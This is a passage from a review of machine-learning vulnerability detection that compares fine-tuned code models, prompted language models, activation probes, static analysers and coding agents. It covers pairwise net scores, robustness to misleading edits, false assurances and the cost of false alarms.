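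### PrimeVul's table recomputed

In the first results on PrimeVul's pairs, Ding and colleagues found that GPT-4 with chain-of-thought prompting got 12.9% of pairs right and a fine-tuned CodeBERT got 1.8%, which seemed to favour prompting. Their table also lists the reversed pairs, so we can calculate the net scores. The intervals below treat the 564 pairs as independent.

| Detector | Flag rate | Net score (points) | 95% interval |
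|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5, fine-tuned | 14% | −0.2 | −1.4 to 1.1 |
| CodeBERT, fine-tuned | 13% | 1.1 | −0.2 to 2.4 |
| UniXcoder, fine-tuned | 13% | 0.4 | −1.0 to 1.8 |
| StarCoder2, fine-tuned | 10% | 1.1 | −0.5 to 2.6 |
| CodeGen2.5, fine-tuned | 13% | 1.1 | −0.8 to 2.9 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 7% | −1.2 | −2.8 to 0.3 |
| GPT-3.5, two examples | 18% | 3.0 | 0.6 to 5.4 |
| GPT-3.5, chain-of-thought | 11% | 0.7 | −2.1 to 3.5 |
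| GPT-4, two examples | 75% | 3.4 | 1.2 to 5.5 |
| GPT-4, chain-of-thought | 65% | 4.6 | 0.8 to 8.4 |

GPT-4 judged seven times as many pairs correctly as CodeBERT, but its lead shrinks to 3.5 points, with a standard error of about 2. Prompting may have had a slight advantage, since three of the four prompted set-ups scored reliably above zero and none of the fine-tuned detectors did. But none of the table's comparisons between GPT-4 and the best fine-tuned detectors is conclusive on its own.

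Thresholds also explain part of the remaining difference. The fine-tuned detectors flagged so little code that even real skill at detection would barely have raised their net scores. If the threshold were set at the midpoint, GPT-4 with chain-of-thought would score about 5 points and CodeBERT about 2.

One training method looks better by the net score than by the pair-correct rate. Ding and colleagues trained UniXcoder to push apart the vectors of functions with different labels, and the model got 13 pairs right and reversed two. Its net score was 2.0 points, with an interval from 0.6 to 3.3, though this variant was the best of several they tried.

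Later experiments make it even harder to say that prompting works better on pairs. A fine-tuned UniXcoder tested by Yun and colleagues had a net score of 5.5 points, slightly more than GPT-4's, while flagging about two thirds of the functions. Reva, a probe trained by Lbath and Amini, scored 18 to 20 points, while direct verdicts from the same language models were near chance. Prompted models have also improved, but unevenly. On 200 PrimeVul pairs, Cichoń and Dmitruk measured 14 points for Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-R1, 7 for GPT-5.2, 5 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −3 for DeepSeek-V3.2, with a margin of error of roughly 6 points for the highest scores.

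### Earlier comparisons by the same measure

Many comparisons between the two kinds of detector use F1 on tests where the benign functions are not repaired versions of the vulnerable ones. Scoring them by recall minus false positive rate instead changes some of the results but not others. The table shows this measure for tests from earlier sections. Flag rates and F1 are percentages, and some flag rates are approximate because they come from rounded scores.

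| Test | Detector | Flag rate | F1 | Recall minus false positive rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou, Zhang and Lo, 368 functions | GPT-3.5, five random examples | 19 | 43.9 | 23 |
| | CodeBERT | 43 | 57.3 | 21 |
| Zhou, Zhang and Lo, 184 functions | GPT-4, CWE examples | 54 | 76.4 | 51 |
| | CodeBERT | 41 | 51.5 | 12 |
| Ouchebara and Dupont, PrimeVul | Llama-3.1, no examples | 90 | 65 | 2 |
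| | Llama-3.1, random examples | 30 | 55 | 28 |
| | UniXcoder | 51 | 77 | 54 |
| Ni and colleagues, MegaVul | ChatGPT, one to six examples | 5 | 7.8 | 8 |
| | LineVul | 15 | 19.5 | 46 |

CodeBERT scored 13 points higher than GPT-3.5 in F1 only because it flagged more functions. Llama-3.1's F1 even fell when its detection improved. Giving it random examples lowered F1 by 10 points but raised recall minus false positive rate by 26 points.

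The larger differences remain after accounting for the flag rate. GPT-4 is still far ahead of CodeBERT in the second test, and the trained detectors are still far ahead in the last two, although ChatGPT's figure is based on only 24 vulnerable functions. The flag rate therefore doesn't explain the best evidence for either view, and the choice of models, prompts and data must explain why the winner changes.

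These figures are also much higher than any score the same kinds of detector get on pairs. UniXcoder gets 54 points when the benign functions are unrelated to the vulnerable ones, and at most about 5 when they are repaired versions of them. A detector can't improve its score on this measure just by raising more alarms, but it can still gain points by recognising the sort of code that tends to need security fixes.

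### What the activations reveal

If a model gives the same verdict on both versions of a function, its activations may not represent the difference between them, or they may represent it without changing the verdict. To find out which, Cichoń and Dmitruk trained linear probes on the models' activations. For each layer, they averaged the activations over a function's tokens and fitted a logistic regression to predict the function's label from that average. They tested on each project using probes trained only on the other projects.

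They scored each method by how often it ranked the vulnerable version above its repair, counting identical verdicts as coin tosses. Chance is therefore 50%. For six open models, they compared the probe with three ways of asking the model itself:

| Method | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Written verdict | 50–57% |
| Probability of "yes" against "no" | 45–55% |
| Activation oracle, an add-on trained to answer questions about activations | 43–52% |
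| Linear probe | 81–82% |

Differences in length greatly inflate the probe's score of 81 to 82%. Most repairs add code, so the repaired version was longer in 87.5% of pairs, and a rule that calls the shorter version vulnerable beats every probe. A fairer test uses the 564 pairs whose versions differ in length by less than 5%. The median probe across 67 models ranked 78% of these pairs correctly, compared with 64% for a classifier that only counts words, so the probes use some information beyond length and vocabulary.

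The probes seem to pick up code that a repair adds. In the 125 pairs where the repair made the function shorter, the median probe got 55% right, close to chance. Such a probe would probably rank the two versions of `read_name` correctly, because the repair adds a check. It would be little help with a flaw that a developer fixes by deleting a dangerous call. "More checks, less risk" is a sensible rule of thumb, but a detector that has learned it would also rate a function as safer for having a useless check.

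Melo and colleagues have some evidence that length does not fully explain the results. In their main dataset, the vulnerable functions were on average 20% longer than the repaired ones, whereas a shortcut based on added code would require the repaired ones to be longer. The direction they computed from the activations still ranked 87 to 88% of pairs correctly. A direction computed from one family of flaws, such as memory errors, ranked 84% of pairs from other families correctly on average, though only 70 to 75% for injection flaws, where an attacker's input runs as a command. In the final layer, however, the share of correctly ranked pairs fell to 70%. That layer feeds the choice of the next word, so part of the signal may be lost before the model writes its answer.

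A smaller experiment in Python found a weaker version of the same gap. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, trained probes on four types of flaw and tested them on 147 real vulnerabilities of other types, each repaired by changing one function. Across five open models, the probes correctly ranked the vulnerable and repaired versions in 61 to 67% of pairs. The models' written verdicts were the same for both versions in 72 to 97% of pairs, depending on the model and prompt. Asking the models to reason step by step and then measuring their probability of answering "yes" narrowed the gap, and the probes did significantly better than this method for only one of the five models. Preliminary probes for types of flaw found mainly in C and C++ did no better than chance, possibly because they had too little training data.

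The probe was trained on labelled pairs and the prompted model was not, so the comparison is partly one between training and prompting. Ranking two versions is also easier than judging one, because it requires no threshold, and Cichoń and Dmitruk don't report how often their probes would classify a single function correctly. They also didn't test a probe on an untrained network of the same design, which would show how much of the signal comes from the text rather than from what the model learned. The results therefore don't show that the models can identify vulnerable functions but fail to report them. Testing whether the models use the signal at all would require altering the activations along the probe's direction and checking whether the written verdict changes.

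## Whether the answers are stable and rest on sound reasoning

Anyone who acts on a single verdict needs to know whether chance or an irrelevant edit could have changed it. A detector should give the same answer when it judges the same function twice, and when a programmer renames `len` to `count` in `read_name` or adds a comment, since neither edit changes what the program does. If the detector explains its verdict, the explanation should identify the real flaw. For example, a model that flags the first version of `read_name` because `store_name` might fail has reached the correct verdict by luck, since its reasoning is wrong.

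Stability is worth little without accuracy, because a program that flags every function never gives two different answers.

### Trained detectors on altered code

A trained detector's weights stay fixed once training ends, so it gives the same function the same probability of being vulnerable every time, although a second detector trained in the same way may give a different one. It also writes no explanation that anyone could check, so the remaining test is how it handles altered code.

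In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme (2023) fine-tuned six sequence models, including CodeBERT, UniXcoder and VulBERTa, on the Devign data and on the data published with VulDeePecker. They then altered the test functions in ten ways that don't change what the program does. On average, accuracy on the Devign data fell by 2.5 points from 65.7%, and F1 on the VulDeePecker data fell by 4.3 points from about 87%, though some edits lowered the scores much more than others.

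| Edit | Accuracy lost on the Devign data (points) |
|---|---|
| Adding blank space | under 1 |
| Renaming the function or its parameters | about 1 or less |
| Removing comments | about 1 or less |
| Reordering the parameters | 2.3 to 10.6 |
| Adding unrelated code as a comment | 2.1 to 11.5 |
| Adding a second function and a call to it | 1.8 to 18.1 |

These are net losses. If an edit makes ten correct verdicts wrong and corrects eight others, the number of correct verdicts falls by only two, although eighteen have changed. The detectors were therefore probably less stable than they appear in the table.

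Bian, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating fix reversal* that trained detectors rate longer functions as riskier, so added comments alone can trigger an alarm. This may be one reason why insertions matter more than new names. A detector that relies on length has learned the wrong feature, and a good test score can hide this. In *Guessing As A Service*, Panebianco, Isgrò and colleagues tested a fine-tuned detector with 91% precision on its test set that recognised none of the vulnerable functions in a small curated set.

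Risse and Böhme found that retraining detectors on code with one kind of edit helped only when the test functions had the same edit. In that case, the detectors regained about two thirds of what they had lost. When the edits differed, the average loss grew to 3.2 points on the Devign data and 5.9 on the VulDeePecker data. Training on a random mixture of the other edits recovered part of the loss.

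Risse and Böhme also tested edits that should change the verdict, by running the six detectors on vulnerable functions from the Devign data paired with their repaired versions. Average accuracy was 43.4%. CodeBERT's was 29.4%, a net score of −41 points, which means it cleared the vulnerable version and flagged the repaired one in at least 41% of pairs. A preference for flagging longer functions could explain accuracy below 50%, since most repairs add code. Wrong labels can't explain it, because although Risse and Böhme could confirm only 68 of 100 sampled functions labelled vulnerable, such errors should pull accuracy towards 50%, not below it. After training on such pairs, the detectors averaged 59.8% accuracy on them.

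Ni and colleagues ran a similar experiment on MegaVul with graph models, sequence models and ChatGPT. The table shows F1 before and after each edit.

| Detector | Original | Comments removed | Comments added | Irrelevant code added | Variables renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign (graph) | 0.122 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.073 | 0.075 |
| ReVeal (graph) | 0.125 | 0.099 | 0.093 | 0.094 | 0.097 |
| IVDetect (graph) | 0.141 | 0.051 | 0.052 | 0.055 | 0.025 |
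| LineVul (sequence) | 0.195 | 0.196 | 0.186 | 0.195 | 0.183 |
| SVulD (sequence) | 0.172 | 0.174 | 0.163 | 0.179 | 0.186 |
| ChatGPT | 0.078 | 0.073 | 0.068 | 0.089 | 0.066 |

The sequence models' F1 scores hardly changed, while the graph networks lost between a fifth and four fifths of theirs. IVDetect ended below 0.056, the F1 from flagging every function in this test set. But it is odd that Devign fell to almost the same score whatever the edit, even when only comments were removed, because a parser normally discards comments before it builds the graph. Something common to all four altered test sets, such as a second run of the parser with different settings, may have caused much of the loss, so the figures are only weak evidence that graph networks are inherently less stable.

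The changes in ChatGPT's scores are too small to interpret. If it found the same three vulnerable functions each time, every score in its row could be explained by a change in false alarms, ranging from ten fewer to fourteen more than the original 50. Repeating the same prompt might have changed that many verdicts.

### The same question ten times

A language model picks each token at random from the likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature 0 the model should always pick the most likely token. Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, tested whether temperature 0 makes the verdicts repeatable. Their test framework, SecLLMHolmes, contains 228 code samples in C and Python. For this experiment they used two vulnerable programs and their repaired versions,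 asking about each with six prompts and repeating every question ten times.

At the recommended temperature of 0.2, all five models in the main results changed their answer to at least one question. At 0, three became consistent, but GPT-4 and one version of Google's PaLM 2 did not. GPT-4's answers about a C program with an out-of-bounds write varied with the prompt's wording and between runs of the same prompt. It found the flaw in eight of ten runs when the prompt called it a helpful assistant, in two when the prompt called it a security expert, and in none when the prompt assigned no role. It judged the repaired version free of the flaw in 59 of 60 runs.

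Two pairs of programs are far too few to estimate how often this happens. Both models are old, but there seems to be no comparable experiment with models from 2025 and 2026. Users also can't always lower the temperature. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of AI systems for code, had to run OpenAI's o3 at its default temperature because it doesn't accept 0.

### Misleading names

Ullah and colleagues also altered their samples. Some edits were neutral, such as random new names and extra blank space. Others were misleading, such as giving unsafe code a reassuring name, or adding a library function with a bad reputation but using it safely. A human expert could still judge every sample. Changing function or variable names led even PaLM 2 and GPT-4 to wrong answers in 26% of cases, and adding library functions did so in 17%.

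Neutral edits did less harm. When GPT-3.5 used its best prompt without examples, none of its correct answers became wrong across 84 neutrally altered samples. CodeLlama's correct answers also held up with the plainest prompt, because its answers hardly depended on the code. In the repetition experiment, the same prompt had made it flag both vulnerable and repaired programs in every run.

Wu and colleagues repeated the test with misleading edits on newer models and, unlike Ullah and colleagues, included a trained detector. They fine-tuned UniXcoder on Big-Vul and compared it with six prompted language models on functions from the same dataset. On unaltered code, UniXcoder's F1 (averaged over both classes) was about 0.85, while the language models scored 0.61 to 0.66. The next table gives the average change in accuracy for UniXcoder and five of the language models under four kinds of misleading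 edit, relative to accuracy before the edit.

| Detector | C | C++ |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −29.1% | −31.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | −21.7% | −20.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −17.4% | −19.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | −17.3% | −10.6% |
| GPT-4o | −6.3% | +6.7% |
| UniXcoder | −2.5% | −6.9% |

Misleading names and fake safety checks changed the answers of all seven detectors, usually in the direction the edit suggested. Models from 2025 still had the weakness Ullah and colleagues found in 2023. Greater general ability didn't prevent this, since the performance of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 fell far more than that of the older GPT-4o.

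GPT-4o's small loss of accuracy somewhat overstates its stability. Some of the edits apply only to vulnerable functions or only to benign ones, and on one such group GPT-4o's accuracy was already too low to fall much further. UniXcoder's result is more impressive because its accuracy started high and stayed high. But it had the advantage of training on Big-Vul, a dataset whose labels a detector can reproduce without recognising the flaw.

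### Right answers for the wrong reasons

One of the programs that Ullah and colleagues used in the repetition experiment replaces certain characters with longer codes. It reserves enough memory for each character to grow fourfold, but an ampersand grows fivefold, so a string of ampersands overflows the buffer. In its first answer, PaLM 2 correctly classified the program as vulnerable, but the reason it gave, that nothing limited the length of the input, was false because the program does limit it. In the fifth run, PaLM 2 classified the program as safe.

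To check the models' reasoning automatically, Ullah and colleagues compared the models' explanations with reference explanations written by security experts. Every model gave some correct verdicts with wrong explanations and some wrong verdicts after correct explanations. In one answer, PaLM 2 identified that a program filtered only one of several dangerous characters, but still classified the program as safe.

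GPT-4 still got up to 43 of the 48 hand-written programs right, but these were mostly short, and each question named the type of flaw to look for. Real functions were much harder. *To Err Is Machine* (Steenhoek, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 language models with several kinds of prompt on SVEN's C and C++ functions, which average 168 lines. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on vulnerable functions and its accuracy on benign ones. Even with its best prompt, no model scored above 54.5%, and GPT-4 scored 52.9%. Scores on simple examples of about 25 lines ranged from 42% to 67%, so length wasn't the only problem.

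Three of the researchers then checked the reasoning in 300 answers that had classified a function as vulnerable. They found no mistakes in 44% of the answers. The table shows how often the models misread particular kinds of code when discussing them.

| What the answer explained | Wrong explanations |
|---|---|
| Bounds check or null check | 80 of 159 (50%) |
| String operation | 3 of 29 (10%) |
| Arithmetic | 8 of 96 (8%) |
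| Pointer operation | 9 of 147 (6%) |
| Reserving or freeing memory | 4 of 81 (5%) |

In a typical case, StarChat reported that a function used a pointer without testing it for null, although the function had tested it three lines earlier. This kind of mistake explains why models flag repaired code, since the repair is often such a check. The 50% is probably higher than the rate over all answers, because Steenhoek and colleagues read only answers that reported a vulnerability, and overlooking a check makes such a report more likely.

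Steenhoek and colleagues' own reading of the answers is also open to question. One function calculates how much memory to reserve by multiplying together two numbers of up to 32,767 and the size of a pointer. GPT-4 warned that the result might not fit in 32 bits. They count this as an arithmetic mistake, but with the 8-byte pointers in their calculation, the product can reach 8,589,410,312, about twice what 32 bits can hold. GPT-4's warning was therefore at least reasonable, though whether this causes harm depends on the size that the memory function accepts.

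Newer models seem to misread code much less. In a preliminary experiment for *Trusting the Tool*, deepseek-chat predicted the output of short Python programs step by step, and the researchers checked 1,257 of its statements against the programs. None of the 337 statements about a program's structure was wrong. Of the statements about particular values, 3.0% were wrong in one test collection and 0.4% in the other. In a later experiment on C and C++ functions, the researchers asked the same model to verify 203 true statements about checks that protect an operation. It confirmed 90% and rejected 2%. The models that Steenhoek and colleagues tested misread this kind of code half the time, although answering a direct question about one check is easier than noticing the check unprompted.

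Reading the code more accurately improved the verdicts only a little. Deepseek-chat classified both versions correctly in ten of 30 PrimeVul pairs. Its statements about individual lines were almost always right, but it left things out and gave the wrong weight to what it had read. When the researchers turned the facts about the code into a checklist, the number of correct pairs fell to five or six, because deepseek-chat tended to label a function safe once it had worked through the list. These observations come from one model and a small sample, but they are consistent with the results of DREA, the agent for Python, where fewer than half of the explanations for correct alarms described the documented flaw.

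### Several flaws in one file

Whether a model finds one flaw shouldn't depend on how many others the file contains. Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Single Bugs*, using files of 7,500 to 10,000 tokens in four languages. A language model, Qwen2.5-32B, rewrote each clean file to contain one, three, five or nine types of flaw from a list of 25. Five models then had to name every type present. The best overall, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, had the following recall.

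| Language | One flaw | Three | Five | Nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 94% | 62% | 54% | 46% |
| C++ | 82% | 44% | 37% | 45% |
| JavaScript | 93% | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| Python | 51% | 40% | 51% | 59% |

In C, Llama found all the flaws in 94% of the files with one flaw but in only 5% of those with nine. Pushkar and colleagues suspect that models stop after a few findings. The numbers don't quite fit that, since Llama found more types when more were present, though not in proportion. It named about 1.9 types out of three, 2.7 out of five and 4.2 out of nine.

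Some of the flaws the models missed may never have been in the files. The procedure for building the files doesn't check that Qwen inserted every flaw requested, and inserting nine flaws into one file without breaking it is harder than inserting one. If Qwen inserted only six of the nine, a model that found all six would score 67% recall. Precision is also close to 100% in nearly every test, which is hard to believe of models that raise so many false alarms elsewhere. The Python results for Mistral look wrong too, because they are identical to its C results. The fall in recall may well be real, but its size is uncertain.

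A function-level detector avoids part of this problem because flaws in other functions can't affect its prediction. A user can get the same benefit from a prompted model by submitting each function separately, but the model then lacks the context of the other functions.

### Trusting a tool's assurances

Many security pipelines give a language model the output of a static analyser, so the model has to detect any errors in that output. *Trusting the Tool* tests this on eleven model configurations, most of them released in 2026, from four Chinese companies. The researchers wrote their own C and C++ analyser, which lists the risky operations in a function, the checks that protect each one and anything left unprotected. This let them replace true notes with false ones about the same operations.

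There were two kinds of false notes. A false assurance is an incorrect statement that a vulnerable function contains the check it lacks. An example for the first version of `read_name` might be that an earlier line limits `len` to 16. A false alarm is an incorrect statement that a repaired function still lacks the check that the repair added. A reader can refute both kinds by reading the function.

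Many of the models missed more vulnerabilities when a note falsely assured them that the code was safe. With true notes, deepseek-chat found 75% of 83 vulnerable functions, and with false assurances it found 64%. The share found fell by 19 points for both GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, 14 for Qwen3.7-flash and 13 for Qwen3.7-max. Notes that falsely warned of a vulnerability did not significantly lower accuracy in any configuration, and sometimes they raised it. On repaired functions, deepseek-chat's accuracy rose from 67% to 79%, apparently because the warning directed it to the right operation, where it found the check.

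A false alarm can't much reduce the accuracy of a model that already flags nearly everything, so the researchers also measured how far each kind of false note moved the verdicts towards its own claim. They chose this measure after seeing the results of four configurations, then wrote down a prediction and tested it on seven new models. The seven averaged 0.16 in favour of assurances (95% interval 0.10 to 0.24), where 0 means that both kinds of note moved the verdicts equally. No outside party recorded when the prediction was made, but the result was consistent across companies, and assurances had the larger effect in six of the seven models.

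This may be because deepseek-chat, in its answers, disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. The model looks for a check when told that it is missing, but seems to stop looking when told that it exists. When the researchers asked it about the statements directly, it rejected 76% of those in false assurances and 79% of those in false alarms. Proving that something is absent may still be somewhat harder, since the model less often rejected all the false statements about a function when they were assurances.

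Giving the two DeepSeek flash configurations true notes on everything the analyser had found raised their accuracy by only 2 points, which could be chance. The experiment used a purpose-built analyser and functions without their callers, so the figures may differ for commercial tools. Even so, the direction of the effect is a reason for caution about telling a model that an analyser has already ruled a problem out.

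### What voting and checking can repair

An obvious remedy for changing answers is to ask several times and take the majority. This works if the model is right more often than not. Suppose a model finds a flaw with a fixed probability *p* in each independent run. A majority of three runs then finds it with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³

which is higher than *p* if *p* is above one half and lower if it is below. GPT-4's three results on the out-of-bounds write at temperature 0, with eight, four and two successes in ten runs, illustrate both cases.

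| Success in a single run | Majority of three | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 40% | 35% | 27% |
| 20% | 10% | 2% |

Voting makes the answer more repeatable in all three rows, but in the last two it also makes the model miss the flaw more often. Flagging a function after a single positive run would catch more flaws but also raise more false alarms, so the voting rule also changes the threshold for flagging a function.

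Voting across different models might correct errors, but only if the models make different mistakes. In the ReasonVul experiment, a majority vote of three different models would have been right on 61% of the functions they disagreed about, somewhat better than chance. Voting doesn't help when the same misleading name leads every run or every model to the same wrong answer.

Misleading names are simpler to deal with, because a program can replace all names with standard ones before the detector processes the code, as Risse and Böhme point out. When Ni and colleagues renamed all variables and parameters, LineVul's F1 fell only from 0.195 to 0.183 and SVulD's rose, which suggests that standard names would do little harm to the performance of sequence models. The loss could be greater for a prompted model, because accurate names help it work out what the code is for. Replacing names also doesn't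 remove a fake safety check.

Asking a model to be careful did not reliably improve detection. In *Trusting the Tool*, presenting each assurance as a claim to verify raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances from 64% to 82% on the first set of functions. On new functions, the rate rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance.

Checking the notes in a separate step worked better. One call to the model tested each note against the code, and a second call judged the function with the refuted notes marked. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate from 54% to 66% when the notes gave false assurances, without lowering accuracy when the notes were true. For qwen-plus, the gain was 6 points and could be due to chance. The method doubles the number of calls. Because the same model does the checking, the method also can't remove errors that the model makes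 even when it looks at the right line.

Running the program is a stronger check, since a crash doesn't depend on how a model reads the code. It can confirm a correct alarm even when the model's explanation is poor, and it can expose many false alarms. But agents such as OpenAnt write tests only for flaws they have flagged. If a model judges a vulnerable function safe because of a reassuring name or a false claim that the code is safe, the agent won't test it and will miss the flaw.

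## What false alarms and cost mean for security pipelines

A missed flaw stays in the program, and someone has to spend time checking each false alarm. Because nearly all functions are benign, a detector can classify most of them correctly and still raise far more false alarms than true ones.

PrimeVul's full test set has 695 vulnerable and 25,216 benign functions, so 2.7% are vulnerable. Suppose a tool finds 60% of the vulnerable functions and wrongly flags 10% of the benign ones, which is slightly better than LineVul did on MegaVul. It would raise 417 true alarms and about 2,522 false ones. If a reviewer needs half an hour for each alarm, the false ones alone would take more than 30 working weeks.

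With π for the base rate, R for recall and F for the false positive rate,

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

which comes to 14% for this tool. On a balanced test the same tool would have a precision of 86%, and on code where one function in a thousand is vulnerable, 0.6%. Real code bases probably have a lower base rate than PrimeVul, because Ding and colleagues took their benign functions from commits that fixed a vulnerability. The many files that no security fix ever touched are missing from the dataset.

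### A limit on false alarms

Ding and colleagues propose a detection score based on how many false alarms a reviewer can tolerate. The operator sets the detector's threshold to flag at most 0.5% of benign functions, and the score is the share of vulnerable functions the detector then misses, so lower is better. On PrimeVul's test set, the limit allows 126 false alarms.

| Detector, fine-tuned on each dataset | Flaws missed on Big-Vul | Flaws missed on PrimeVul | Flaws found on PrimeVul |
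|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 77.3% | 89.9% | 70 |
| CodeBERT | 81.8% | 88.8% | 78 |
| UniXcoder | 62.3% | 89.2% | 75 |
| StarCoder2 | 69.1% | 89.6% | 72 |
| CodeGen2.5 | 61.7% | 91.5% | 59 |

CodeBERT, the best of the five detectors on PrimeVul, finds 78 flaws and raises 126 false alarms, so 38% of its alarms are correct. The differences between the detectors on PrimeVul are small enough to be chance, but those on Big-Vul are not. F1 scores alone would not have shown the Big-Vul differences. CodeT5 and UniXcoder are less than a point apart in F1 there, but under the limit on false alarms, CodeT5 misses 77% of the flaws and UniXcoder misses 62%.

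CodeBERT loses fewer flaws under a stricter threshold than one might expect. Its published accuracy and F1 imply that it found about 107 flaws and raised about 223 false alarms at its ordinary threshold. Tightening the threshold to meet the limit removes about 97 of the false alarms and loses 29 of the flaws. A detector that flagged functions at random under the same limit would find three or four flaws, so CodeBERT has learned something useful about where flaws tend to be, even though it misses most of them.

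The 0.5% false positive rate is a choice, and Ding and colleagues accept that the tolerable rate varies. At 0.5%, a team with one reviewer and a million functions would still face 5,000 false alarms. An operator also has to set the threshold using older labelled code and hope that the false positive rate stays the same on new code.

### Why a prompted model is hard to tune

This adjustment requires a number for every function, but a prompted model usually returns only a verdict of vulnerable or not. If it flags 5% of benign functions, the operator can't adjust a threshold to lower the rate to 0.5%. Ding and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 only on pairs, so neither model has a detection score to compare with CodeBERT's.

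An operator can set a threshold as long as the detector gives riskier functions higher scores. To know in advance how likely a function at that threshold is to be vulnerable, the operator also needs the scores to be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of functions that score 0.8 are vulnerable. Trained detectors are often poorly calibrated because calibration depends on the base rate, the share of all functions that are vulnerable. A score of 0.8 that is correct on balanced data corresponds to a probability of only about 10% at PrimeVul's base rate.

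Researchers have tried several ways of getting a usable score from a language model. One is to use the probability that the model assigns to "yes" relative to "no". In Cichoń and Dmitruk's test, this probability ranked pairs no better than guessing, though it might do better on unrelated functions. The confidence gap that Farr and colleagues measured was useful only when the prompt included solved examples.

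Another way to get a score is to ask the model the same question several times and count the positive answers. Three runs give four possible scores, and the strictest rule is to flag a function only when all three are positive. If all three runs flag the same 2% of benign functions, this rule can't bring the false positive rate below 2%. More runs give a finer scale but multiply the cost, and they don't correct errors that the model makes every time.

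A probe such as Reva produces a score, but only for open models. For closed models, the practical alternative is to accept too many findings at first and remove the false ones later, as most whole-project tools do.

### Language models and static analysers on whole projects

*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of such tools and compares eleven of them. Two are general coding agents, OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.4) and Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4.6). Four are traditional static analysers (CodeQL, Semgrep, SpotBugs and the Clang Static Analyzer). The other five are research systems that place a language model inside a fixed procedure. In IRIS, for instance, the model lists the functions through which outside data enters a project and the functions where that data could do harm. CodeQL then searches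 for paths from the first group to the second, and the model reviews the results.

The team first ran the tools on C, C++ and Java projects with 265 known flaws of eight CWE types, such as memory leaks, path traversal and command injection. They then ran them on 24 current projects or parts of projects, including several sections of the Linux kernel, with an unknown number of flaws. The table combines both experiments. All the research systems ran on GPT-5.4. Several tools support only some of the flaw types, so their totals are smaller. For tools that gave very many warnings, the share of false ones is estimated from samples of up to 300 warnings per project.

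| Tool | Known flaws found | Warnings on current code | False warnings | Average time per project | Average cost per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 165 of 265 | 44 | 20% | 15 min | $5.38 |
| Claude Code | 192 of 265 | 131 | 79% | 13 min | $9.67 |
| IRIS | 33 of 105 | 268 | 79% | 36 min | $2.02 |
| INFERROI | 33 of 50 | 1,068 | 96% | 44 min | $12.99 |
| RepoAudit | 2 of 110 | 453 | 95% | 197 min | $85.15 |
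| KNighter | 0 of 110 | 270 | 96% | 105 min | $2.36 |
| LLMDFA | 1 of 39 | 10 | 100% | 25 hours | $58.29 |
| CodeQL | 37 of 265 | 6,874 | 85% | 21 min | none |
| SpotBugs | 23 of 155 | 1,008 | 86% | 3 min | none |
| Clang Static Analyzer | 0 of 110 | 345 | 86% | 61 min | none |
| Semgrep | 7 of 215 | 369 | 93% | 1 min | none |

The two general agents found far more of the known flaws than anything else, but these flaws are public and may have been in the models' training data. On the current code, Claude Code raised three times as many warnings as Codex, but 28 of its warnings were real, compared with 35 of Codex's. Li and colleagues suggest that Codex checks more before it reports. Codex made 32 tool calls per warning, compared with 21 for Claude Code.

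Codex's low rate of false warnings needs some caution because Codex also graded the warnings, including its own. It inspected the repository for each of 6,442 sampled warnings and decided whether the flaw was real. Researchers checked 621 of these labels and agreed with 94%. They checked at most five warnings of each kind per tool and repository, so they must have seen most of Codex's 44. Codex's sample is also small. In C and C++, two of its 22 warnings were false, which gives a 95% interval of about 1% to 29% for the false-warning rate.

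Some warnings counted as real may also not be vulnerabilities. CodeQL raised 6,345 warnings about null pointers in gpac, a multimedia project, and 76% of those sampled were false. That would leave about 1,500 real flaws of this type, while Codex reported four. It seems more likely that most of the 1,500 warnings point to missing checks that no attacker could exploit than that Codex missed almost all of them. If so, the table understates the share of false warnings for someone who cares only about vulnerabilities.

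The specialised systems did poorly even with a strong language model. IRIS found 43 known flaws with GPT-4 and 33 with the newer GPT-5.4, although the switch cut its warnings on current code from 2,789 to 268. RepoAudit found two flaws and Codex found 66, even though both used the same model. Li and colleagues conclude that a rigid procedure can keep a good model from performing well.

### What causes the false alarms

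Li and colleagues spent more than 150 hours reading 355 warnings and drew up a list of causes. Codex then sorted all 5,896 false warnings by that list. In 63% of them, the tool had misclassified harmless code as relevant to security, for example by treating an ordinary method that stores a value as a dangerous operation. IRIS with GPT-4 produced nearly a third of all the false warnings, and without it the share falls to 52%.

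Another 15% came from missing context. Claude Code reported a memory leak in the Linux kernel because a function can return early without releasing what it has reserved, but the function's caller detects the failure and releases the memory. As with `read_name`, the agent could have found this by opening the caller. In 9% of the cases, the tool overlooked an existing check or release.

Most of the missed flaws had a related cause. Large projects wrap basic operations in their own functions, and a tool that doesn't recognise the wrapper misses the flaw. One leak involved memory reserved by `nlmsg_new`, in a file of more than 17,000 lines. Both agents searched the file for familiar function names, which didn't include that one. When the researchers supplied a list of each project's functions for reserving and releasing memory, Codex went from finding 68% of the 50 known leaks to 90%, Claude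 Code from 80% to 96%, and CodeQL from 6% to 56%. The researchers' list was perfect and a maintainer's might not be, but writing one takes little work compared with reading false alarms.

Li and colleagues excluded methods that judge single functions, including trained detectors such as CodeBERT, because these methods don't produce warnings for a whole repository. The study therefore can't show whether an agent is worth its extra cost over CodeBERT.

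### What the tools cost to run

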